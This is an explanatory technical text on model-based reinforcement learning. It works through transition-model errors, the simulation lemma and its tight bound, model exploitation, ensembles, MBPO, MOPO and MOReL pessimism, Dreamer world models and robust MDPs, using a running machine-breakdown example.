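A planner with the right reward function can still choose badly if its transition model is wrong. Suppose the machine breaks in one fast hour out of five (p = 0.2), but the operator believes it breaks in one out of twenty (p̂ = 0.05). At gamma = 0.9, always running slow is worth 10. The operator expects always running fast to be worth 13.79 and therefore chooses it, but its true value is 7.14, so the regret is 2.86.

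The predicted value is off by 6.65, and the resulting choice loses 2.86 in value. The size of the prediction error is only loosely related to the loss from the choice, and most of the theory is about the prediction error.

### The simulation lemma

The standard result on prediction errors is the simulation lemma, which comes from Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. It limits the gap between a policy's value in the model and its value in the real MDP. Let δ_R be the largest error in any reward. Let δ_T be the largest share of next-state probability that the model puts on the wrong states, over all states and actions. For the machine, δ_R is 0 and δ_T is 0.15. If rewards lie between 0 and Rmax, the usual modern form of the lemma is

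|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ δ_R/(1 − gamma) + gamma · δ_T · Rmax/(1 − gamma)²

for every state and every policy. The effect of a reward error grows with the effective horizon, and the effect of a transition error grows with its square.

The proof takes the Bellman equation for a fixed policy, once with the true T and R and once with the estimates, and subtracts. The difference in value has three parts:

- The error in the immediate reward is at most δ_R.
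- The two models average the next state's value with different probabilities. Moving a share δ_T of the probability from the best state to the worst changes that average by at most δ_T · Rmax/(1 − gamma), which is then discounted by gamma.
- The next state's value is itself wrong. If W is the largest error in any state, this part is at most gamma · W.

So W ≤ δ_R + gamma · δ_T · Rmax/(1 − gamma) + gamma · W, and solving for W gives the lemma.

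Kearns and Singh measured the error in each transition probability separately and asked how accurate a model must be for every policy's value to be within epsilon of its true value. They needed the answer for E³, an exploration algorithm that counts a state as known once it has tried every action there often enough for the lemma to apply. E³ plans in a model that merges all unknown states into one, then follows either a policy that does well among the known states or one that is likely to reach an unknown state. The number of visits it requires grows with the fourth power of 1/epsilon. Halving epsilon therefore requires sixteen times as many visits, whereas the simulator bound given earlier requires only four times as many samples.

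### Why the lemma overcounts

For the machine, the lemma gives an error bound of 0.9 × 0.15 × 2/0.01 = 27, which is uninformative because no policy can be worth more than 20.

The same recursion with the machine's own numbers shows where the excess comes from. If E is the error for always running fast, then

E = 0.9 × 0.15 × 7.14 + 0.9 × 0.95 × E,

which gives 6.65. The lemma replaces 7.14, the value really at stake in a breakdown, with 20. It also replaces 0.95 with 1, as if a machine that has broken in the model could go on producing new errors.

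Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, identify this second mistake as the main weakness of the usual proof. It lets the model misplace a fresh 15% of the probability at every step, so after seven steps it has misplaced 105%. They track the overlap instead, meaning the probability that the two models still place on the same states. Each step preserves at least a share 1 − δ_T of the overlap, so after t steps at least (1 − δ_T)^t remains. After seven steps that is 32%, and at most 68% of the probability is in the wrong place. Adding up the largest possible difference in reward at each step gives

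|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ Rmax/(1 − gamma) − (Rmax − δ_R)/(1 − gamma(1 − δ_T)).

For the machine, this is 20 − 2/0.235 = 11.49. When both errors are very small, the new and old bounds are nearly equal.

This is the tightest bound possible using only these quantities, because a two-state MDP attains it. In one model, the first state earns the maximum reward and always leads back to itself. In the other, it earns δ_R less and leads with probability δ_T to a second state that earns nothing and cannot be left. With correct rewards, this is the machine run fast with p = 0 in one model and p = 0.15 in the other. The values are 20 and 8.51, a difference of 11.49. The error in p is 0.15, as before, but it changes the value more here because the model with p = 0 has no breakdowns to cut the earnings short. Lobel and Parr point out that δ_T acts like a change to the discount factor. Here it raises the chance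 that the earnings end at each step from 0.1 to 0.235.

The table keeps p = 0.2 and p̂ = 0.05 and changes only gamma:

| Gamma | Actual error for always fast | Tight bound | Usual bound | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 6.65 | 11.49 | 27 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 24.0 | 187.4 | 2,970 | 200 |

People often call this growth "compounding error" because a small mistake in each predicted step becomes a large mistake about the distant future. The error can compound only up to a limit, which the usual bound does not account for.

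### From a wrong value to a wrong choice

The largest error in the table, at gamma = 0.99, causes no regret because the operator runs the machine slow, which is best whether p is 0.05 or 0.2. At gamma = 0.5, running fast is best for both values of p. The mistaken belief changes the operator's choice only when gamma is between about 0.83 and 0.95, where the threshold for running fast falls between the two values of p.

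A bound on prediction errors still gives a bound on regret. Let π* be the best policy in reality and π̂ the best policy in the model. The regret of π̂ is the sum of three differences:

| Difference | On the machine |
|---|---|
| True value of π* minus its predicted value | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Predicted value of π* minus predicted value of π̂ | 10 − 13.79 = −3.79 |
| Predicted value of π̂ minus its true value | 13.79 − 7.14 = 6.65 |
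| Regret | 2.86 |

The second difference is never positive because the planner picked π̂, the policy with the highest predicted value. The other two are prediction errors, so the regret is at most 2B if no prediction is off by more than B.

The factor of two arises because the model can undervalue the best policy and overvalue another. Suppose the machine has two fast settings that both earn 2 an hour. Setting A never breaks the machine, and setting B breaks it with probability 0.002. The model puts the probability at 0.001 for both, so it values both at 19.82, and the planner may well pick B. The true values are 20 for A and 19.65 for B. The regret is then 0.354, just under twice the tight bound of 0.178 on the error in each prediction.

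These bounds use the largest error anywhere, but developers usually train models to be accurate on average. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) argues that average accuracy is the wrong target, since a model can be right about 99% of transitions and wrong about a crucial one that a policy learns to repeat. If only 1% of the hours in a log are fast, a model with p̂ = 0.05 has an average error of 0.0015 on that log, but an operator who always runs fast faces the full error of 0.15 in every hour that the machine works. Reward models with low test error were unsafe to optimise for the same reason.

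Dann and colleagues choose the model whose largest error in value over all policies is as small as possible. This standard is stricter than requiring only that the model get the best achievable value right, but looser than requiring it to reproduce everything. Reproducing everything would be wasteful. In their example, a model can ignore a television playing static in the background without getting any policy's value wrong. Requiring only the correct best value would be too weak. Suppose that in a model of the machine, a fast hour breaks it with probability 1/9 and a slow hour with probability 0.05. The best value in this model is 10, which is correct, but it comes from always running fast.

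### Model exploitation

The title of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* states its main result. The paper defines model exploitation by copying the definition of a hackable pair of rewards. For a given reward function and set of policies, two transition models T and T̂ are exploitable if the set contains policies π and π' with

J(π) > J(π') under T, and J(π) < J(π') under T̂,

where J is a policy's value. The machine with p = 0.2 and p̂ = 0.05 qualifies, with always slow as π and always fast as π'.

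Whether the models are exploitable depends only on how they rank the policies. If the operator's estimate p̂ were 0.5, the predicted value of always running fast would be 3.64, about half the true value of 7.14. The models would still not be exploitable, because slow is best under both.

The machine is a simple case. If p and p̂ are on the same side of 1/9, the two models rank all policies identically, including those that choose at random. If they are on opposite sides, the ranking is exactly reversed. At p = 1/9, every policy has the same value. With more choices, one might hope for models that get some comparisons wrong without reversing any, for example by treating two unequal policies as equal.

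The paper's central theorem rules this out when the set of policies contains an open set, the same condition as in the theorem of Skalse and colleagues. Under that condition, any two value functions that are not constant and do not rank all policies the same way will rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders.

For a fixed policy, the Bellman equation is a system of linear equations, so the policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities. As with two rewards, if the two value functions rise fastest in different directions at some policy, then some small change to that policy raises one value and lowers the other. If the directions agree throughout a small region, the two functions rank the policies there identically. The values of a ratio of polynomials in a small region determine its values everywhere, so the rankings also agree everywhere.

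The theorem is about value functions, so it applies whether they differ because of a wrong T or a wrong R. It gives the earlier theorem about hackable proxies when applied to rewards, and for transitions it implies that a model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or ranks them all equally. As with rewards, considering only near-best or nearly deterministic policies does not rule out exploitation. The earlier proof for rewards could not simply be reused, because a policy's value is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities.

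For a finite set of policies, there is almost always a proxy reward that ranks the policies differently from the true reward without reversing any pair. The paper shows by example that transition models have no such guarantee. The example has two states, and the starting state is equally likely to be either. Each state has a right action that earns 1 and a wrong action that earns 0. Whatever the transitions are, a policy that takes the right action in both states earns 1 at every step, and a policy that takes the wrong action in both earns nothing. The value of a policy that is right in only one state always falls strictly between the two. Every transition model therefore ranks these three policies in the same order, so no model can rank them differently from the true transitions, even without reversing a pair.

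Nothing in the example can be exploited, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. It shows that the guarantee for rewards does not carry over to transition models. The paper leaves open which finite sets of policies do allow imperfect but safe models.

Any single case of model exploitation can also be reproduced with a wrong reward and the correct transitions. If the operator knew that p was 0.2 but credited each fast hour with 3.86 instead of 2, always running fast would again appear to be worth 13.79. A wrong transition model cannot always reproduce the effect of a wrong reward. Suppose one action earns 1 in every state, another earns nothing, and the planner is choosing only between always taking the first and always taking the second. A wrong reward can reverse the ranking of these two policies, but an error in the transitions has no effect on the value of either.

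### How far ahead a wrong model can plan

The definition counts any reversal, however small, so meeting it is little indication of danger. The paper therefore adds a tolerance. Two models are ε-exploitable if one policy is better than another by more than ε under one model and worse by more than ε under the other. The prediction errors for the two policies must then add up to more than 2ε, so at least one must exceed ε. If Lobel and Parr's bound is at most ε, the models therefore cannot be ε-exploitable.

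Setting the bound equal to ε and solving for the effective horizon gives what the paper calls the safe horizon. For rewards between 0 and 1,

H = [ 1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ_T) ] / 2.

If the effective horizon, 1/(1 − gamma), is at most H, the models are not ε-exploitable on any set of policies. A condition that is rougher but simpler to remember is that the effective horizon should be below √(ε/δ_T).

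Dividing all rewards by 2 lets us use the formula on the machine. If the operator wants to rule out reversals larger than 1, which is 0.5 on the new scale, the safe horizon with δ_T = 0.15 is 2.6 hours, but the operator's horizon is 10 hours. For a 10-hour horizon to be safe, p̂ would have to be within 0.006 of the true p, and for a 100-hour horizon, within 0.00005.

Estimating p to within 0.006 with 95% confidence takes about 18,000 fast hours when p is 0.2, but 50 fast hours were enough to pick the right policy 95% of the time. The guarantee requires far more data because it has to hold for every MDP and every pair of policies. The formula is tight for an MDP in which the two models swap the effects of the safe and risky actions, but reversals are smaller in ordinary cases. At gamma = 0.9, the paper's two examples of exploitable three-state models had reversals of up to 0.66 and 4.35, compared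 with theoretical limits of 8.79 and 8.52.

A planner that cannot get more data could shorten its horizon. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, showed that this can help. They separate the discount factor that defines the problem from the one the planner uses. If h is the true effective horizon, k the shorter one used for planning and n the number of samples for each state and action, then with high probability the regret is at most

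Rmax · (h − k) + 2 · Rmax · k² · √(L/(2n)).

The first term is the loss from ignoring the distant future, and the second is the loss from using an estimated model. L depends on the logarithm of the number of policies that could be optimal under some transition model. If k is 1, the planner considers only immediate rewards, and normally just one policy could be optimal. As k grows, this number rises to include almost every policy. Jiang and colleagues compare this to overfitting in statistics, where a flexible model fits the noise in a small sample. A short horizon limits the policies the planner can choose from, which makes it less likely to fit the errors in T̂.

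An experiment tested planning with a reduced discount factor on 1,000 random MDPs with ten states and two actions, using data from 5 to 50 short runs. The true discount factor was 0.99. The planning discount that gave the lowest regret was well below that on average, and it rose with the amount of data. Choosing the discount by testing each candidate on held-out data worked nearly as well as the best fixed choice at every sample size.

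A short horizon protects against errors in T̂ only when the important consequences arrive soon. It suits these random problems because each action can lead to half of the states and few mistakes have lasting consequences. It does not suit the machine. If the operator plans with the safe horizon of 2.6 hours (gamma = 0.61), the true model and the wrong one agree, as the theorem guarantees, but both favor running fast. That choice still has a regret of 2.86 at the gamma of 0.9 that the operator cares about. The first term in the bound of Jiang and colleagues is a warning of this, since it is 14.8 on its own. A longer horizon would have worked better. With gamma = 0.96, even an operator who believes that p is 0.05 runs the machine slow.

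### Separating transition errors from reward errors

Many systems learn both T̂ and R̂ and then train a policy entirely on simulated experience. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, asked how much each model contributes to the final error. They considered problems where the state is a list of numbers, such as positions and speeds, and nothing is random. The transition error e_T is then the largest distance between the predicted next state and the real one, and e_R is the largest error in the reward. Their bound on the error in a policy's value is

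e_R/(1 − gamma) + e_T · gamma · L_R(1 + L_π) / [ (1 − gamma)(1 − gamma · L_T(1 + L_π)) ].

The constants L_R, L_π and L_T limit how much the reward, the policy and the next state, respectively, can change when their inputs change slightly. An error in the state can grow by a factor of at most L_T(1 + L_π) in one step, including the effect of the policy's response to the wrong state. The bound holds only if gamma times this factor is below 1, so that discounting shrinks errors faster than the dynamics enlarge them.

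For example, take gamma = 0.9, L_R = 1 and L_π = 0.5. The bound multiplies the reward error by 10. It multiplies the transition error by about 42 if L_T is 0.5 and by about 245 if L_T is 0.7. If L_T is 0.75, the condition fails and there is no bound. A model with the same one-step prediction error can therefore be accurate enough when small disturbances die out but useless when the system magnifies them.

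Timor and colleagues checked the bound in 525 simulated tests, and it held in all of them. It was usually very loose, at about 65 times the actual error in the median test. The factor was 29 on a standard control problem with linear dynamics and 286 on artificial problems. But in the worst tests of both kinds, the actual error reached 99.9% of the bound, so a developer cannot reliably estimate the error by dividing the bound by 65.

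They also measured how quickly the two errors shrink with more data, using small neural networks in an artificial environment. Ten times as much data cut the reward error by about 89%, but the transition error by only about 22%. Much of the difference is probably due to the reward being one number and the next state being many, and the exact rates will vary between environments. If the pattern is general, a developer who is collecting a lot of data and can choose what kind should collect mostly transition data, unless reward labels are hard to learn from.

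Their formula for the best split between transition and reward samples multiplies the ratio of the two errors by the relative costs of the samples and by the sensitivities L. On the linear control problem, the formula overstated the right ratio of transition samples to reward samples by a factor of about 2,000 when it used worst-case sensitivities. It was typically within about 6% of the right ratio on nonlinear test problems when the sensitivities were measured at the actual policy. Measuring them requires evaluating the policy under many slightly altered models, which may take too much computation for large systems.

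Random errors also behave differently in the reward model and the transition model. Timor and colleagues prove that independent, zero-mean noise in the rewards leaves the policy gradient correct on average. Averaging over more runs reduces the effect of this noise but does not remove a systematic error in the reward.

Errors in transition probabilities can distort values even when the errors average to zero. Suppose half of all operators estimate p at 0.05 and the other half at 0.35, so the average estimate is the correct 0.2. The first group values always running fast at 13.79 and the second at 4.82. The average is 9.31, well above the true 7.14, because underestimating the risk of a breakdown raises the value more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. Jiang and colleagues warn that this also affects tests of a policy in a second model estimated from held-out data. The values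 computed from that model are wrong on average even though its estimated probabilities are right on average.

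## Learning a transition model and training inside it

A learner that builds its own transition model can also correct it with more data. In Dyna, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1990, learning the model and improving the policy take turns:

1. Act in the real environment and record each state, action, reward and next state.
2. Fit a transition model T̂ to the record, and a reward model if R is unknown.
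3. Start from recorded states and use T̂ to generate imagined experience.
4. Improve the policy on the imagined experience.
5. Return to step 1 with the new policy.

This loop tends to correct overestimates of an action's value but can leave underestimates in place. Suppose a factory has a supply of machines with p = 0.2, and the first model has p̂ = 0.05. The policy runs the machines fast, and the breakdowns soon raise the estimate. But if p is 0.05 and the first model has p̂ = 0.5, the policy runs every machine slow. It then collects no data about fast hours, so the regret stays at 3.79.

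Real trials cost money and imagined ones take only computing time, so developers want to train the policy as much as possible between rounds. More training also gives the policy more opportunity to exploit errors in T̂, which most of the methods below try to prevent.

### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of models that differ in their starting weights or in the random sample of data they learn from. The members should make similar predictions where data are plentiful, so disagreement is a sign that data are scarce.

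Suppose a log contains ten fast hours, one of which had a breakdown. Each ensemble member draws ten hours from the log at random, with replacement, and estimates p as the fraction that had breakdowns. The members' estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.095. With 1,000 fast hours and 100 breakdowns, it falls to about 0.0095.

This can go wrong even in such a simple case. If a log of ten fast hours contains no breakdowns, no member's sample contains any either, so all the members agree on a p̂ of zero.

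An ensemble also multiplies the computation needed for training. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it "computationally daunting" to train an ensemble of diffusion models, which make predictions by removing noise in several steps.

### Short rollouts from real states

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) proposed model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which uses many short rollouts, or sequences of imagined steps, instead of a few long ones. Each rollout starts from a real recorded state, follows the current policy for k steps and draws each next state from a randomly chosen member of an ensemble of learned models. Dyna's original scheme is the case k = 1.

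Their analysis shows what determines the best k. Let ε_π be the largest difference between the current policy and the one that collected the data, and ε_m the model's error on the states that the current policy visits. Both measure the share of probability in the wrong place. The true value of the policy is then at least the value estimated from the rollouts minus

2 · Rmax · [ gamma^k · ε_π/(1 − gamma)² + k · ε_m/(1 − gamma) ].

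The first term shrinks as the rollout length k increases, because longer rollouts depend less on the old policy. The second term grows because each step adds model error. Adding a step to a rollout of length k improves the bound as long as gamma^k · ε_π is greater than ε_m. With gamma = 0.9, ε_π = 0.1 and ε_m = 0.05, the best length is seven steps.

An earlier version of the bound assumed that a policy change of ε_π adds 2ε_π to the model's error. Under that assumption, an extra model step never improves the bound, so the best rollout length k is zero and the model isn't used at all. Janner and colleagues therefore measured how the error grew as the policy changed, and found that it grew more slowly when the model had more training data. The case for using the model rests partly on that measurement. MBPO needed less data than earlier model-based methods and matched the final performance of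 the best model-free ones.

Short rollouts limit how far errors accumulate, but they don't correct an error in the first step. If p̂ is 0.05, the estimated value of always running fast still settles at 13.79 when learned entirely from one-hour rollouts, because every update uses the wrong chance of a breakdown. A fixed k is also crude when the model is accurate in some places and not in others. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts the rollouts to where the model seems reliable.

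### Pessimism when no new data will come

Offline learning never returns to step 1, so no breakdown will correct an optimistic p̂. Two methods from 2020 instead make the planner pessimistic about unfamiliar actions.

*MOPO* (2020) subtracts a penalty from the reward:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ · u(s, a),

where u(s, a) estimates the model's error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the penalty is large enough to cover the effect of the true error, the resulting policy π̂ satisfies

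J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λ · ε_u(π) for every policy π.

Here ε_u(π) is the discounted total of u that π encounters in the model. The learned policy is therefore nearly as good as any policy that stays where the model is accurate. This guarantee is weak if every good policy has to visit states and actions that the data doesn't cover.

Suppose p is 0.2 and p̂ is 0.05. With a penalty of x on each fast hour, the predicted value of always running fast is (2 − x)/0.145. A penalty of 0.96 lowers the prediction from 13.79 to the true value of 7.14, and any penalty above 0.55 makes the planner choose slow. But if p really is 0.05, the same penalty causes a regret of 3.79.

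Choosing u is the difficult part. *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that nobody can calculate the model's true error without knowing T. MOPO instead uses the largest standard deviation that any ensemble member predicts for the next state. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) calls this measure "max aleatory", meaning it reflects randomness in the world rather than a lack of data.

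The machine example illustrates the difference. If "working" counts as 1 and "broken" as 0, the standard deviation after a fast hour at p = 0.05 is 0.22, and more data does not reduce it. With λ above about 2.5, the planner never runs the machine fast, even when its estimate of p is exact and running fast is best.

*MOReL* (2020) uses a cutoff. It compares the predictions f₁, f₂, … of the ensemble's members and treats a state and action as unknown if

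max over i, j of ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖ > threshold.

In the pessimistic model, every unknown action leads to an extra state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and where the reward is −κ. Known actions keep their predicted transitions and their usual rewards. If MOReL classifies fast hours as unknown and κ is zero or more, a fast hour is worth at most 2, so the planner runs the machine slow.

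Someone still has to choose the threshold or λ. A strict threshold discards useful imagined experience, and a loose one lets in states the model cannot predict, as *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids a fixed penalty by treating predicted return and uncertainty as two objectives, which gives a range of policies from optimistic to pessimistic.

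### Latent states and the Dreamer line

A camera image contains too many pixels for a model to predict reliably over many steps. A latent-state model compresses each image into a shorter list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how that list changes. The Dreamer line of algorithms, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues began in 2019, trains policies on imagined sequences of latent states. *World Models* (2026) describes how the program can pass gradients back through such a sequence to calculate how a small change in an early action would affect the value predicted many steps later.

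*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3, the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch without human data or a training curriculum. DreamerV3 learned by playing for up to 100 million steps.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, removed the playing. Their Dreamer 4 learns from 2,541 hours of recorded human games in three phases:

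1. A video model learns to predict what happens next from past frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions.
2. A policy learns to imitate the players, and a reward model learns to predict recorded events such as crafting a tool.
3. The policy practises inside the video model. It earns the predicted rewards and pays a KL penalty for departing from the imitation policy.

The penalty has a similar purpose to MOPO's u, but it works by keeping the policy close to actions in the record and doesn't require an estimate of where the model is wrong. In the second phase, half of the training sequences showed players completing a task. The researchers did not train the video model on those, because it might then have predicted success too often.

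Hafner and colleagues tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long games in new worlds. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of them and found a diamond in 0.7%. A version of Google's Gemma 3 model trained to imitate the same players made the pickaxe in 11%. No earlier agent had found diamonds after learning only from recorded data.

Experienced players need about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to find a diamond in Minecraft. Dreamer 4's discount factor of 0.997 gives it an effective horizon of only 333 steps, or 17 seconds of play, so it works toward the diamond through a fixed list of intermediate tasks.

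The team also had a person attempt 16 tasks, such as building a wall, inside the video model. The person completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model they tested. The new model has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes change for no reason.

Robotics researchers now train policies in video models too. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that one such system, World-Gymnast, improved robot policies more than training in conventional simulators did. Another, World-VLA-Loop, repeats Dyna's fifth step with a much larger model, feeding the new policy's attempts back into it. The reason, according to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), is that a fixed simulator fails most often in the states that a changed policy visits.

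### When the ensemble agrees and is wrong

Ensembles became popular with models of directly measured quantities such as joint angles, but they work less well with latent states. In *Biased Dreams* (2026), Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues trained Dreamer's usual type of latent model on four simulated control tasks, with five runs of each. They added an ensemble of five predictors and compared 50-step rollouts with the simulator's results for the same actions.

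The error in the predicted body positions kept growing, but the disagreement did not. In rollouts from unfamiliar states, the disagreement started high and quickly fell to the level for familiar ones. The rollouts had drifted towards latent states that were common in training, where the members agree, while the real body was somewhere else. The model also overestimated rewards, probably because many of the common states came from successful behaviour. A penalty like MOPO's or a cutoff like MOReL's would miss such errors if it relied on this disagreement.

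Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested whether disagreement reveals a change in the world itself. In their simulated task, a robot pushes a T-shaped block, and three predictors forecast the next latent state from camera images. The researchers changed the physics halfway through 200 runs and compared each run with an identical one without the change. "Surprise" is the difference between the prediction and the image that then arrived:

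| Change | Error in block position | Disagreement | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 0.77 | × 2.08 |
| Higher friction | × 1.45 | × 1.07 | × 1.30 |
| Sudden shove | × 11.2 | × 1.00 | × 5.08 |

A change in lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement by 13%, more than any of the physical changes did. Without any change, disagreement predicted the true error reasonably well one step ahead, with a rank correlation of 0.56. By step 15 of an imagined rollout, the correlation had fallen to 0.22.

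Khan and Šiljak traced the problem to the predictors, which had not learned to use the block's motion. Replacing the two earlier frames with copies of the current one removed all evidence of that motion but hardly changed the prediction error. A floor that changed how the block moved therefore did not make the predictors' outputs disagree. A more varied ensemble would probably not help. Surprise does respond to the change, but only after the robot has acted.

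The three predictors trained for only about 5% as many steps as the published model they copied, and the study covers one task. But the published model also ignored the block's motion, so short training does not explain the result.

### Does better prediction lead to better decisions?

A more accurate transition model does not always produce a better policy. For the machine with p = 0.2, the estimate p̂ = 0.5 led to the right policy and the closer estimate p̂ = 0.05 did not. Video models have the same problem. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) warns that a video generator can produce realistic futures and still be an unreliable simulator for control, for instance if it gets the effects of actions wrong.

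One response is to train the model to predict only what decisions depend on. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, turns the current observation into a latent state and updates that state for each action it considers. It learns to use these states to predict the reward, the value and the moves that a search would choose, and it never has to predict the next board or screen. MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, although only AlphaZero had the rules for its search.

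In 2020, Christopher Grimm and colleagues gave this idea a formal basis called value equivalence. Choose a set of policies π and a set of functions v that assign a value to each state. A model is value equivalent to the real environment if both give the same result for

Σ π(a | s) · [ R(s, a) + gamma · Σ T(s' | s, a) · v(s') ]

in every state, for every π and v in the two sets. The first sum runs over actions and the second over next states. If the sets contain every policy and every function, only a model with the right transitions passes. Smaller sets allow simpler models.

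For example, suppose p = 0.2, a working machine is worth 10 and a broken one is worth 0. The average value after a fast hour is 8. A model could therefore send the machine every time to an imaginary "worn" state worth 8, and the planner would still make the right choice. But if the price of parts doubles, the correct average becomes 16, and the model is wrong until someone retrains it. An accurate estimate of p would still be usable. Value equivalence also doesn't guarantee correct values for policies outside the chosen set.

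Some evidence also favours ordinary prediction. Experiments that stopped either the reward and value signals or the image reconstruction from shaping DreamerV3's latent states showed that the algorithm relied mostly on reconstruction. In the Dreamer 4 experiments, a policy that imitated players did better when it started from the video model than from Gemma 3. Images provide feedback at every step, whereas rewards in Minecraft are rare, so learning to predict images can help a policy even though many of their details are irrelevant.

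Prediction accuracy can therefore be a good training objective for a model but a poor measure of its quality. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* recommends checking whether a learned simulator ranks policies correctly and whether training policies in it improves their real-world performance.

### Repairing the model where policies use it

Pessimism keeps a policy away from the model's errors but doesn't correct them. It can even preserve them, because a cautious policy that also collects the data rarely visits states where the model is inaccurate. *Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for learners that imitate an expert. A cautious policy performs the task, while a second policy explores states where the ensemble's predictions disagree but from which, according to the model, the cautious policy could return to expert-like behaviour. The exploring policy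 controls 150 steps of a 500-step episode.

Dann and colleagues want a simulator that gets the value of every policy right, and they search for its errors more directly. They train a policy whose reward is the model's prediction error, so the policy learns to reach the transitions that the model predicts worst, and they then train the model on the data collected there. They prove that the largest error in any policy's value is at most a constant times the highest total reward that a policy trained this way can earn.

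They tested this on five simulated bodies, using initial data with too few difficult events such as ground contact. Their method reduced the prediction error in the difficult regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. On the pendulum, the error in those regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081, but the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076. The comparison gives their method an advantage, because the baseline learned only from the initial data.

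A second experiment is more informative about decisions. Each method built a simulator from a million real steps, and a new policy then trained entirely inside it. Policies trained in Dann and colleagues' simulators came close to the best real performance on all four control tasks. Policies trained in simulators built by ordinary prediction, using data from a reward-seeking policy, failed on three. The two methods differed in both the data and the training objective, so we can't tell which mattered more. Dann and colleagues' method also needs a real environment where large errors are safe to investigate, and investigating them on the machine would mean running it fast until it breaks.

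Where new trials are impossible, people may still be able to recognise a bad prediction. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) uses comparisons to correct the transition model instead of the reward. The labeller sees two imagined transitions and picks the more realistic one. Asking about realism rather than success matters because someone who judges success at a maze may prefer an agent that walks through a wall, since it arrives sooner.

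The method uses the Bradley–Terry formula from RLHF but replaces the reward with the log-probability of the transition under T̂. For two possible outcomes x and y of the same action, this gives

P(x preferred to y) = T̂(x | s, a) / [ T̂(x | s, a) + T̂(y | s, a) ].

RENEW asks most often about states where an ensemble disagrees, then retrains the model and repeats. The researchers first trained a model on 500 transitions from a maze and then used 1,600 comparisons to correct it. The table gives the percentage of transitions that the model predicted correctly:

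| Maze | Before correction | Comparisons from random states | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

On the puzzle game Sokoban, RENEW improved the model, while comparisons from random states made it worse. Comparisons carry little information, though, and a model trained on them from scratch needed about a million to reach an error comparable to that from 1,000 recorded transitions. The labels came from a program that had access to the correct answers, not from people. The tests also measured only prediction errors, not the performance of policies trained in the corrected models.

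The formula works better for impossible events than for uncertain ones. If a breakdown has probability p = 0.2, a labeller who always judges survival more realistic drives the estimate p̂ towards zero. To recover the right value, labellers would have to choose survival in 80% of comparisons, which would require them to know p already.

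## Planning for the worst case over a set of models

Even after careful data collection, several transition models may fit the evidence. A robust Markov decision process replaces the single estimate T̂ with an uncertainty set U, which contains every transition model the planner considers plausible. The planner then looks for the policy with the best worst case:

max over π of [ min over T in U of J(π, T) ],

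where J(π, T) is the value of policy π if T is true. Researchers often describe this as a game. The planner picks a policy, and an opponent then picks the model in U under which that policy does worst.

Suppose the operator of the machine knows only that p is between 0.05 and 0.2. At gamma = 0.9, always running slow has a value of 10 for any p, while the value of always running fast falls from 13.79 at p = 0.05 to 7.14 at p = 0.2. The robust planner runs slow because its worst case is better. This guarantees 10 but gives up 3.79 if p is really 0.05.

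The penalties that MOPO and MOReL use in offline learning are a rougher form of the same pessimism. A robust MDP requires specifying exactly which models to guard against.

### The robust Bellman equation

According to *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021), work on this problem goes back to Satia and Lave in 1973. Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui developed a more complete theory in 2005. Their robust Bellman equation adds a minimum to the ordinary one:

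V(s) = max over a of min over P in U(s, a) of [ R(s, a) + gamma · Σ P(s') V(s') ].

Here U(s, a) contains the possible next-state probabilities after action a in state s. Value iteration still converges, for the same reason as in an ordinary MDP.

To check the answer for the machine, let the working state be worth 10. The bracket for fast is 2 + 0.9 × (1 − p) × 10, which is lowest at p = 0.2, where it is 9.2. The bracket for slow is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. The larger value matches the assumed 10, so the equation is solved and the policy is to run slow.

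### Rectangular sets

The equation lets the opponent minimise separately for each state and action. This matches the original game only if every combination of these separate choices is itself a model in U. Iyengar called this property rectangularity, and researchers now distinguish two versions:

- In an (s,a)-rectangular set, the opponent chooses separately for every state and action.
- In an s-rectangular set, the opponent chooses separately for every state, but the choices for different actions in the same state may depend on each other.

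Grand-Clément explains why rectangularity helps by looking at the problem from the opponent's side. Once the policy is fixed, the opponent faces an MDP with the same states, where its "actions" are the possible next-state probabilities and its rewards have the opposite sign. Rectangularity ensures that the opponent's choice in one state never restricts its choices in another, as in an ordinary MDP, so value iteration finds the worst case.

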